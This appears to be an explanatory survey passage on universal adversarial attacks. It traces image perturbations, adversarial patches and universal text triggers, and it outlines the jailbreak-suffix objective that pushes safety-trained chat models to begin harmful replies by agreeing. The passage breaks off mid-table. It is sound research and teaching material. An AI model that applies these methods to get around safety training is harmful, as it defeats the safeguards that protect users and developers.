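# Universal adversarial attacks, from image perturbations to jailbreak suffixes for language models

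## Background: adversarial examples, tokens and safety training

A universal adversarial attack is a single fixed change that makes a machine-learning model fail on most inputs it is added to. The change may be a faint pattern of pixels laid over photographs, a few words in front of a sentence, or a string of text at the end of a request to a chatbot. These attacks grew out of an earlier discovery, adversarial examples, in which the attacker finds a separate change for each input.

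### Classifiers, loss and gradient

An image classifier is a function from a picture to a label. Its input is a list of numbers. A grey-scale image h pixels high and w pixels wide is a list of hw brightness values, and a colour image needs three times as many, for red, green and blue. The classifier outputs a probability for each possible label and chooses the label with the highest probability. The network's last step, the softmax, turns raw scores (logits) into these probabilities, which sum to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the network as $F$ and the label it assigns to an image $x$ as $C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection used in many of the experiments on images, choose among 1,000 labels.

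The loss measures how far the network's output is from a desired output. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss. Each adjustment is based on the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. An attacker can use the same algorithm but hold the weights fixed and treat the pixels as the adjustable numbers. This produces the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value and shows whether brightening or darkening each point in the image would raise the loss.

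### How large is a change?

An attack on an image is interesting only if the picture still looks the same to a person, so researchers need to measure the size of the change. If $r$ lists the change to each pixel value, its $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single shift, $\max_i |r_i|$, and its $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$. The two norms can rank changes differently. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. Shifting every value by 1 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1 and an $\ell_2$ norm of about 388. Shifting only one value, from 0 to 255, gives 255 for both norms, so this change is smaller by $\ell_2$ but much larger by $\ell_\infty$.

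Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one change that fools a classifier on most images. They limited the change to an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 10 or an $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000. The average ImageNet picture has norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so either limit is roughly 4% of the average image's norm. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, describe the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10 as the popular choice, usually written as 10/255 for pixels rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both norms only approximate what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

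### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda photograph that the network labels correctly before the alteration and incorrectly after it, although the two pictures look identical. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

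Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and stated the search for them as an optimization problem. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, the goal is to find the smallest $r$ (in $\ell_2$ norm) for which the classifier assigns $l$ to $x + r$, while every pixel of $x + r$ stays within the legal range. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimized the sum of $c$ times the size of $r$ and the loss on the label $l$, then searched for the smallest constant $c$ at which the minimizing $r$ still changed the label to $l$. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the procedure found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original. In one demonstration, the network labelled a whole column of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after they were altered.

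The direction of a disturbance mattered far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with optimized changes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, left the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes found by optimization, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero on the model they were made for.

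Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for why such small changes can have large effects. In a model that only multiplies each of the $n$ input values by a weight and adds the results, an attacker can shift each value by $\epsilon$, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Every shift then increases the sum, so the total increase is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The effect grows with the number of values, even though no value shifts by more than $\epsilon$. For the 150,528-value image above, the combined effect is about 150,000 times that of shifting one typical value. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel, and their expected total is zero.

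Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step,

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J),$$

where $J$ is the loss and $\nabla_x J$ its gradient with respect to the input. Each pixel moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the answer of the ImageNet network GoogLeNet in their demonstration. On MNIST they used a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, which people can still read through without trouble because the digits are nearly pure black and white. There a simple classifier erred on 99.9% of the altered digits, and a deeper network erred on 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

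Each of these attacks is computed for a single image. To fool the classifier on a new photograph, an attacker has to compute a new change, which requires access to the model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues contrast this with a universal perturbation, which the attacker computes once and then adds to each new picture.

### What the attacker can see

Both methods above use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attack that uses such knowledge is called white-box. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and justifies this strong assumption as a way to test against the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model's insides and can at most send it inputs and read the answers.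 Some services return probabilities, which reveal more than the final label alone, while others return only the label. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights.

A black-box attacker can also avoid making many queries by finding an adversarial example on their own model and trying it on the target. An example transfers if it fools a model other than the one used to find it. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in their first paper on adversarial examples. Examples made for one small digit-reading network fooled a second, wider one 6.6% of the time, and examples made for the wider network fooled the first 20.3% of the time. Those rates are modest, but larger random noise fooled neither network.

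A universal perturbation works across images but does not necessarily transfer to other models. In the glossary of *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) warn against confusing universality with transfer. A pattern can fool one classifier on nearly every photograph and have no effect on another.

### Language models and tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so a text becomes a sequence $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ of whole numbers from 1 to $V$.

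Those numbers only identify tokens, so the model cannot do useful arithmetic on them. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector, in a table with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. After that, the model computes with continuous quantities, as an image classifier does, and backpropagation can compute a gradient with respect to an embedding. But an attacker who follows that gradient arrives at a vector that usually matches no token. A pixel's brightness can change from 120 to 121, but a word has no neighbour that close, and swapping even one token can visibly change a sentence's meaning. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) names this discreteness as the main reason automatic attacks on language models had lagged so far behind attacks on image models.

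The model outputs a probability $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ for every token in the vocabulary, which is the chance that the token comes next given the text so far. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. If three tokens in a row have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the phrase has probability 0.36. The negative logarithm of this probability, about 1.0, can serve as a loss in the same way as a classifier's cross-entropy. An attacker can therefore choose a phrase, treat it as the "label", and look for an input that makes it likely.

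Chatbot software places the user's message in a chat template before passing it to a language model. The template starts with a system message from the developer, followed by a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and continues it from the last marker. The user controls only the message, but it reaches the model through the same channel as the developer's instructions, and NIST traces many weaknesses of these systems to that fact. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form that expects a name.

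### Safety training, refusal and jailbreaks

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token on a huge body of text, most of it from the internet. This pre-training gives the model its general abilities, but also leaves it able to produce insults, dangerous instructions and other harmful content found in the text. Developers then train it further to answer helpfully and decline harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. Safety training is the part of this work that concerns harmful requests. Zou and colleagues call it "alignment", a deliberately narrow use of the word,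 and describe it as a repair to a model that can already generate harmful content.

Safety training aims to make a language model refuse harmful requests, typically with an apology and a sentence declining to help. When a request is harmful, the training makes the opening words of a refusal the most likely continuation after the marker for the assistant's turn.

Refusals are formulaic, so early work on automated attacks identified them by their wording. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of more than two dozen stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "illegal". This rule is easy to apply but crude, since it counts gibberish as a success and a full answer that mentions that the act is illegal as a refusal. Success rates for attacks on chat models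 therefore depend on the judge, which may be a phrase list, another model or a person, and rates from different judges are not directly comparable.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets around such restrictions. People found most early jailbreaks by hand, through trial and error. NIST sorts these manual methods into two families. One sets the model's goals against each other, for instance by asking it to play a character who never refuses. The other puts the request into a form that the model can read but that safety training did not cover, such as Pig Latin or a less common language.

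Jailbreaks and adversarial images are mathematically similar, since in both cases an attacker alters the input to make an unwanted output likely. The two differ in what counts as a failure. A slightly altered photo of a panda still shows a panda, so anyone can see that the classifier is wrong. The change has to be small because a large one could alter what the picture shows. A jailbreak usually comes from the user, who doesn't need to hide the change and can add a long string of nonsense if it works. The model then does what the user asked, and its answer is a failure only by the developer's rules.

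### Dates

Researchers had fooled linear spam filters by 2004, but the work that led to universal attacks began with Szegedy and colleagues in December 2013 and the fast gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues a year later. Both altered one input at a time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published universal perturbations in October 2016. In December 2017, *Adversarial Patch* presented a printed sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen object, a toaster in the demonstration, in any scene where someone places it. Wallace and colleagues extended the idea to text with universal triggers in August 2019, and Zou and colleagues published jailbreak suffixes for chat models in July 2023.

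## Universal perturbations: one change that fools a classifier on most images

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded in 2014 that the direction of a change matters more than the particular image, and that adversarial changes therefore generalize from one image to another. Two years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations for all six networks they tried.

### The definition

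Let $\mu$ be the distribution from which the images come, in this case natural photographs, and let $\hat k(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives to image $x$. A vector $v$, with one entry for each pixel value, is a universal perturbation if it meets two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The first condition caps the size of the change, measured in a chosen norm, at $\xi$. The second requires that the label of a randomly drawn image change with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.2, at most one image in five may keep its label. The definition does not fix $\delta$, and Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that there is no natural success rate above which a perturbation counts as universal.

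The second condition compares the network's new label with its own earlier label, not the true one. The fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, therefore differs from the loss of accuracy. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial Training* that the fooling rate even goes up when the perturbation corrects a mistake. VGG-16, one of the six networks, labels 70.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly before any attack. If its fooling rate is higher than 70.9%, some of the changed labels must already have been wrong.

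### The algorithm

Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, separated by decision boundaries. To fool the classifier on an image, an attacker has to move the image's point across a boundary. A universal perturbation is a single change, added to every image, that moves most of the points across a boundary.

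Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build the push from a sample of images, starting with $v = 0$. The algorithm adds the current $v$ to the first image and checks the label. If the label has changed, it goes on to the next image. If not, it looks for the shortest extra push that changes the label,

$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \hat k(x_i+v+r)\neq \hat k(x_i),$$

and adds $\Delta v_i$ to $v$. The sum may now exceed the size limit, so the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector that respects the limit, a step called projection. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10, projection cuts every entry above 10 back to 10 and raises every entry below −10 to −10. Under an $\ell_2$ limit it shrinks the whole vector in proportion. After the last image the algorithm returns to the first, and it stops when $v$ fools the desired share of the sample.

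The shortest push is hard to find exactly for a deep network, so the 2016 paper approximates it with an earlier method, DeepFool. DeepFool treats the boundaries near an image as flat, steps straight toward the nearest one, and repeats this until the label changes.

A toy case with three images of two pixels each shows how the procedure works. Image A changes its label once $v_x \ge 1$, image B once $v_y \ge 1$, and image C once $(v_x+v_y)/\sqrt2 \ge 1.2$. At first there is no size limit on $v$. Image A keeps its label at $v=(0,0)$, so the algorithm adds $(1,0)$, the shortest push that flips it. Image B still keeps its label, so the algorithm adds $(0,1)$ and reaches $(1,1)$, which has length 1.41. Now $(v_x+v_y)/\sqrt2$ is 1.41, which is above 1.2, so image C flips without a push of its own.

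If the length is limited to 1.3, the push for image B again leads to $(1,1)$, which is too long, and projection shrinks it to about $(0.92, 0.92)$. Both entries are now below 1, so images A and B return to their original labels and only C stays fooled. More passes don't help, because every push that flips A or B makes the vector too long and projection undoes the flip. The vector $(1, 0.8)$ would be better, since its length is 1.28 and it fools both A and C.

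The full-scale algorithm has the same weakness. Shafahi and colleagues note that its outer loop is not guaranteed to converge. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted a universal perturbation that was small enough and fooled enough images, not the smallest or best one, and finding one is sufficient to show that such perturbations exist.

### Fooling rates

For the main experiment, the team ran the algorithm on 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten for each of the 1,000 labels. They then tested the result on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used.

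| Network | $\ell_\infty$ limit 10, images used in the search | $\ell_\infty$ limit 10, new images | $\ell_2$ limit 2,000, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on those used in the search. The largest drop under either limit was 2.4 percentage points. In a small demonstration, GoogLeNet also mislabelled perturbed photographs the researchers had taken with a mobile phone.

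The $\ell_\infty$ limit allows a longer vector than the $\ell_2$ limit does, because a shift of 10 in every value of a 224-by-224 colour image has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 3,880. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were still easier to fool under the $\ell_2$ limit, perhaps because it lets the attacker make large shifts in a few places.

On CaffeNet, the universal perturbation changed the label of 85% of validation images, while random vectors with the same $\ell_2$ norm of 2,000 changed only 10%. The adversarial change for one randomly chosen image, the sum of such changes over the whole sample, and the average ImageNet picture also fooled far fewer images at comparable sizes. The sum is the most informative of these controls because, like the algorithm, it adds up per-image changes, but it never checks which images the running total already fools.

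### How many images the attacker needs

Using a sample of 500 images, the algorithm found a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so at least half of them had no image in the sample.

Later work confirms that small samples can be enough, but also that the 2016 algorithm uses them poorly. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reran the algorithm with 500 images and fooled GoogLeNet only 16% of the time. With the full 10,000 images, they fooled GoogLeNet 55% of the time and ResNet-152 57% of the time, compared with 79% and 84% in the original paper. The original figures probably depend on details of the run, such as the number of passes over the sample.

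Other methods need less data. A 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes one that computes a perturbation from the network's internal responses to just 64 images and fools the network on more than 60% of the validation set. The survey also lists attacks that use none of the network's training images. One replaces them with photographs from the COCO collection and reaches fooling rates between 77% and 92% on five networks. Fast Feature Fool, from 2017, uses no photographs. It looks for a pattern that drives the activations in every layer as high as possible, and it fooled one network 81% of the time and three others between 44% and 56%. Research on data-free attacks continues, for example in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025).

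A universal perturbation can overfit if it is trained on too few images, just as a network can overfit its training data. *Semantic Router* (2025) describes single perturbations against language models that also take images. When the researchers confined the perturbation for one model, LLaVA, to a frame and trained it on ten images, it succeeded on nearly all of those ten but on only 10% of new images. With 50 training images, success on new images rose to 95%. Both percentages are rough because the test set held just 20 images.

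### Many perturbations, few labels

A network has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled their sample of images into five different orders and obtained five different perturbations for GoogLeNet. The angle between any two was at least 84 degrees, which corresponds to a normalized inner product of at most 0.1, yet the five patterns looked alike. Two random vectors of the same size (150,528 entries) typically have a normalized inner product of around 0.003, so a value near 0.1 could still reflect some common structure.

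The wrong answers were much less varied. For each of the 1,000 labels, the researchers found the wrong label that most of its images received after the perturbation, and drew an arrow from the first to the second. The drawing fell into separate clusters, and in each cluster most arrows pointed at a single label, which the team called a "dominant label". The algorithm is not designed to favour any label, because each push goes to the nearest boundary. The researchers hypothesised that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so that a push in almost any useful direction ends up in one of them, but they did not test this.

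Goodfellow and colleagues had seen something similar in 2014 with pure random noise. When their digit-reading network was confident that such noise showed a digit, it chose 5 in 45.3% of cases and never chose 8. A comparable network for small colour photographs chose "frog" for 49.7%. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports that a newer universal attack moved a very high share of predictions to a few labels, whereas each ImageNet label normally accounts for about 0.1%. The most common label after the attack was the one the network gives to the perturbation by itself.

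Dominant labels also explain how one change can fool a classifier on nearly every image. A change that pushes every image to the same label fails only on images that already have that label. These may be half the images if the classifier has two labels, but only 0.1% if it has 1,000 equally common labels.

### The objective that later attacks share

The 2016 definition counts changed labels, and a count is awkward to optimize. A very slight adjustment to $v$ usually changes no label at all, so the count gives no hint about which way to move. The loss does respond to slight adjustments. Shafahi and colleagues therefore replaced the count with the average loss over $N$ images:

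$$\max_{\|v\|_p\le\xi}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(x_i+v),$$

where $\ell$ is the network's ordinary training loss. The search resembles training, except that $v$ changes and the weights do not. At each step the attacker takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to $v$, moves $v$ in the direction that raises the loss, and projects it back to the allowed size. There is no separate search for the shortest push on each image.

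Maximizing the average loss can favor the wrong perturbation, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and one image can dominate the average. Suppose one candidate perturbation gives a loss of 60 on one image and 0.1 on nine others, for an average of 6.1. A second candidate gives a loss of 4.6 on all ten, which corresponds to a probability of 1% for the right label. The second fools the classifier on every image, but the first has the higher average and would be chosen. Shafahi and colleagues solve this by capping each image's loss. With a cap of 9, which they used in their tests, the first candidate's average drops to about 1, so the second would be chosen.

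They compared the two approaches on the same 5,000 images with ten passes each, under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10. The 2016 algorithm lowered the validation accuracy of Inception-V1, a version of GoogLeNet, from 69.7% to 40.7%, and the average-loss method lowered it to 19.8%. On VGG-16, accuracy fell to 36.0% with the 2016 algorithm and 22.5% with the average-loss method. The average-loss method was also about 20 times faster on Inception-V1 and 6 times faster on VGG-16.

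Zhang, Xu and colleagues refined the method further by giving the perturbation a harder opponent. For each batch, they first adjust a copy of the network's weights slightly, and then the images, so that the copy becomes more confident in the original labels. Only then do they update $v$ to raise the loss. Their tests put three methods side by side on five networks, all with the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10:

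| Method | Fooling rates with 10,000 images | Fooling rates with 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm, as re-run in 2025 | 55–84% | 16–49% |
| Plain average loss | 86–96% | 19–89% |
| Average loss with adjusted network and images | 93–98% | 84–97% |

Changing the objective produced most of the gain when there were many images. The refinement helped most when there were few, but it was slow. On VGG-16, the search took 2 hours 21 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for the plain method. All five networks date from 2015 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer designs.

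Nothing in the average-loss objective requires pixels. In general terms, the attacker solves

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathcal L(f(x\oplus a))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs, $a$ is the one change, $\mathcal A$ is the set of changes the attacker may use, and $x\oplus a$ is the input after the change. The loss $\mathcal L$ is low when the model $f$ gives an answer that the attacker wants. If the attacker only wants the model to stop giving the original label, $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary loss with a minus sign. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) uses essentially this definition, describing a universal adversary as one that maximizes the expected loss over the data. In practice an attacker estimates the expectation from a sample, so the sample's size and variety matter.

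The attacks in the following sections differ mainly in their choice of $a$ and $\mathcal L$. *Adversarial Patch* uses a sticker as $a$ and also averages over its random positions, sizes and rotations. Wallace and colleagues use a short sequence of tokens, called a trigger, and average over the texts in a dataset. They describe triggers as a new form of universal adversarial perturbation. Zou and colleagues look for one suffix that lowers the sum of the losses over many harmful requests, where the loss is low if the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

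Attacks on images also still use this objective. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) applies it to software that controls a surgical robot from camera images. The attacker computes one fixed pattern from the training data and adds it to every frame during the operation to disrupt or steer the robot's movements.

### Universal, input-specific, transferable and targeted

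A universal change is harder to find than an input-specific one, which is made for a single image, and it has to be larger. According to Shafahi and colleagues, changes of 2 per pixel value often do serious damage when the attacker computes a separate one for each ImageNet picture, while earlier universal perturbations used 10. A network that withstands every input-specific change up to some size also withstands every universal change up to that size, but the reverse is not always true.

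Universal perturbations can now be smaller and still work, at least on some tasks. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) attacks models that trace the outline of an object through a video. Its perturbation does about as well at a size of 4/255 as the previous best did at the usual 10/255.

Universal perturbations also lose less of their effect than input-specific ones when shifted across the image. Park and colleagues shifted both kinds sideways or upwards in a test with ten labels. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the input-specific ones dropped to a success rate of 10%, the level of chance, while the universal ones kept some of their effect.

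The 2016 paper calls its perturbations "doubly universal", across images and across networks, which slightly blurs the difference between universality and transfer. In experiments by Park and colleagues, universal perturbations transferred to other networks less often than input-specific ones.

The success rate of a targeted universal attack is the share of images that receive the label the attacker chose. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues accepted any change of label, so their attack was untargeted. The difference is smaller in practice because, as Park and colleagues observe, untargeted universal perturbations generally push most images towards a single dominant label, though the attacker does not choose which one. *Adversarial Patch* describes a sticker that is both universal and targeted, but it replaces part of the image entirely, so it does not meet the first of the two conditions in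 the 2016 definition, that the perturbation be small.

### Seven lessons for language

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied only image classifiers and made no predictions about language. Still, a reader could have drawn seven lessons from the work on images about how universal attacks might carry over to text.

1. Such attacks exist. If one faint pattern fools a network on nine photographs out of ten, one string of words might make a language model fail on most texts.
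2. A few examples suffice. An attacker could collect a few hundred sample texts, search for a string that works on them, and expect it to work on texts outside the sample.
3. The attacks transfer. The perturbation for VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks on more than 53% of images, so a string found on one language model should work on others too.
4. Shared directions explain them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues traced their results to a small set of directions along which a classifier is weak for most images at once, and a language model might have such directions as well.
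5. The attacks pull inputs towards a few outputs. A language model under attack would then give much the same wrong answer to very different texts.
6. Training on the attacks helps only partly. When the 2016 team trained VGG-F further on perturbed images and then attacked it afresh, the fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, and repeating the cure brought no further gain.
7. Smallness is the point. The size limit comes first in the definition, and a classifier's mistake is striking because the picture looks unchanged. By analogy, an attack on text would have to be a change that a reader overlooks.

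## Universal triggers: from added noise to added words

Fourteen months after the paper on universal perturbations, Tom Brown and four colleagues at Google dropped the limit on the perturbation's size. *Adversarial Patch* describes their attack, a visible sticker that can use any colours and covers one part of a scene, leaving the rest unchanged. The first universal attacks on text, in 2019, mostly resemble this sticker more than faint noise, because an added word is always visible.

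### The adversarial patch

In the demonstration, the team photographs a banana and a notebook on a table, and the network VGG-16 labels the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers put their printed sticker on the table and take another photograph, the network labels it "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The team made the sticker by following the gradient of an average loss, but they averaged over more than images. At each step they pasted the patch $p$ into a training image $x$ at a random location $l$, after a random transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of size. If $A(p,x,l,t)$ is the resulting picture and $\hat y$ the label they wanted, the patch is

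$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

The formula does not limit how much the pixels may change. A patch that covers 2% of a 224-by-224 colour image can change about 3,000 of its 150,528 values by up to 255 each. The $\ell_2$ norm of the change can therefore reach about 14,000, seven times the limit of 2,000 in the 2016 experiments.

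As a control, the team pasted a picture of a real toaster into test images. They tested each patch size on 400 images, at random locations. The optimized patches were far better than the toaster picture at making the network report a toaster, so they do more than show it a toaster. The team could also disguise a patch as a tie-dyed peace sign and keep much of its effect. A patch had some effect on a phone app it had not been trained on, but only if it filled a large part of the picture.

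The team's explanation is that a photograph can contain several objects, but the classification task accepts only one label. A network therefore has to learn which object stands out most, and the patch is "much more salient" than any real object. They ran no experiment to test this. *LaVAN* (2018) disputes the explanation with visible noise that covers at most 2% of the picture and no part of the main object. The noise works on almost any image, and the network gives its wrong answers with very high confidence. But a small patch could still be salient to a network, so its size alone doesn't rule out the team's explanation.

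### Is a text trigger closer to a patch or to noise?

Triggers and patches both put something conspicuous in one place and leave the rest of the input unchanged. The attacker limits the extent of the change, as a share of the image or a number of tokens, but not its strength. With text this is the only option, because a token is either present or absent. *Adversarial Patch* also notes that attackers may not need to hide the change, because many systems run without a person checking each input.

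A trigger resembles a patch, but it adds words without deleting any, whereas a patch replaces the pixels under it. Training a patch at random locations makes it work almost anywhere in the picture, but researchers optimized the text triggers of 2019 for one position, and some lost much of their effect when moved.

Patches and faint noise may also differ less than they appear to. A 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes an analysis of how much the image and the perturbation each contribute to a network's output. With a universal perturbation, the output follows the perturbation, and the image behaves like noise added to it. Input-specific perturbations do not dominate in this way. In a universal perturbation made to produce the label "sea lion", a person can recognise something like a sea lion. This suggests that a faint universal pattern, like a patch, works as a feature that overrides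 the rest of the input.

The patch is therefore the closer predecessor in form and in the limits on the attacker, but the effect on the network may be much the same in both cases. Wallace and colleagues cite both the patch and the 2016 paper when they explain why an attacker would want a universal attack.

### Three text attacks and the problem of length

An image classifier takes pictures of a fixed size, so a pattern with one entry per pixel fits all of them. Sentences vary in length, so a list of changes with one entry per token would fit only some of them. In 2019, researchers got around this by either inserting the same words into every text or making the same change to every token.

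The first approach was to insert words. In 2019, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, looked for a sequence of words that raises a classifier's average loss when inserted at the same position in every text. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-author Pascal Frossard had also worked on the 2016 paper. "Universal" here means that the words and their position stay the same however long the text is, so the words make up a smaller share of a longer text.

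Their search starts from random words. For each word, it takes a step along the gradient in the embedding space and then switches to the vocabulary word whose embedding is closest in direction to the result. They tested it on AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, with an LSTM classifier, a network that reads a text one word at a time. The classifier got 93.4% of the stories right. Adding one adversarial word to the beginning of every story cut its accuracy to 49.7%, and adding three cut it to 25.4%, about chance level. Five random words lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. Most of the adversarial words were technical terms that are rare outside science and technology news, and the classifier moved stories to that category, which corresponds to the dominant label in the image experiments.

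The drop from 93% to 50% depends heavily on the network and on the word's position. An LSTM that reads in both directions was still 89.1% accurate with one word added at the beginning, but only 28.5% accurate with three. The plain LSTM was 88.7% accurate when the single word came at the end of the story and 92.0% accurate when it came in the middle.

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, objected that inserted words are unlikely to preserve a sentence's grammar or meaning, so they went back to a small change with a size limit. Their "token-agnostic" attack adds the same vector $\delta$, with a norm of at most $\epsilon$, to the embedding of every token. The total change grows with the length of the text. If $\delta$ has the maximum norm, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change over $m$ tokens is $\epsilon\sqrt m$, so with $\epsilon = 0.2$ it is 1 for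 25 tokens and 2 for 100.

Gao and Oates attacked BERT, a language model that they had fine-tuned on four classification tasks. On movie reviews, a vector of norm 0.2 lowered its accuracy from 92.9% to 58.5%, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. A vector found with a tenth of the training data was about as effective as one found with nine tenths. They also tried giving each word in the vocabulary its own adversarial vector, which was slightly less effective, lowering accuracy to 60.8%. Since the separate vectors could all equal the single vector, the weaker result must come from the search, not the form of the attack.

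Shifting the embeddings is the nearest text equivalent of faint noise, but no one can type the result, because the shifted embeddings match no words. To get back to text, Gao and Oates replaced one word in each sentence with the word closest to its shifted embedding. The evidence that this step works is weak. Their examples come from a task in which the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in one of them the replacement puts "a" in front of a plural noun, so the classifier is right to change its answer from acceptable to unacceptable.

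### How Wallace and colleagues search for a trigger

Wallace and colleagues, who worked in parallel with Behjati and colleagues, also inserted tokens, but they used a different search and attacked a wider range of tasks. For them, a trigger is universal if it works when joined to any input from a dataset. Where a model answers questions, they narrow this to any paragraph paired with a question of one type, such as "who" questions. They want the trigger $t_{adv}$ that minimizes the average loss on a chosen wrong answer $\tilde y$ over texts $t$:

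$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal T}\big[\mathcal L(\tilde y, f(t_{adv};t))\big].$$

This is the average-loss objective from the work on images, with tokens in place of pixels. The attacker first chooses the trigger's length and fills it with a neutral word such as "the". The search then repeatedly replaces tokens, using the gradient to estimate which replacement would help most. This first-order token swap adapts HotFlip, an earlier method for attacking individual texts. If the token in position $i$ has the embedding $e_i$, the search chooses the vocabulary embedding $e'$ that minimizes

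$$(e'-e_i)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L .$$

The difference $e'-e_i$ is the vector from the old token's embedding to the new one's. Its dot product with the gradient estimates how much the swap would change the loss, and a negative value means the loss should fall.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token lies at $(0,0)$, and the gradient there is $(1,-2)$. Three other tokens are available:

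| Candidate | Calculation | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $1\cdot1+1\cdot(-2)$ | −1 |
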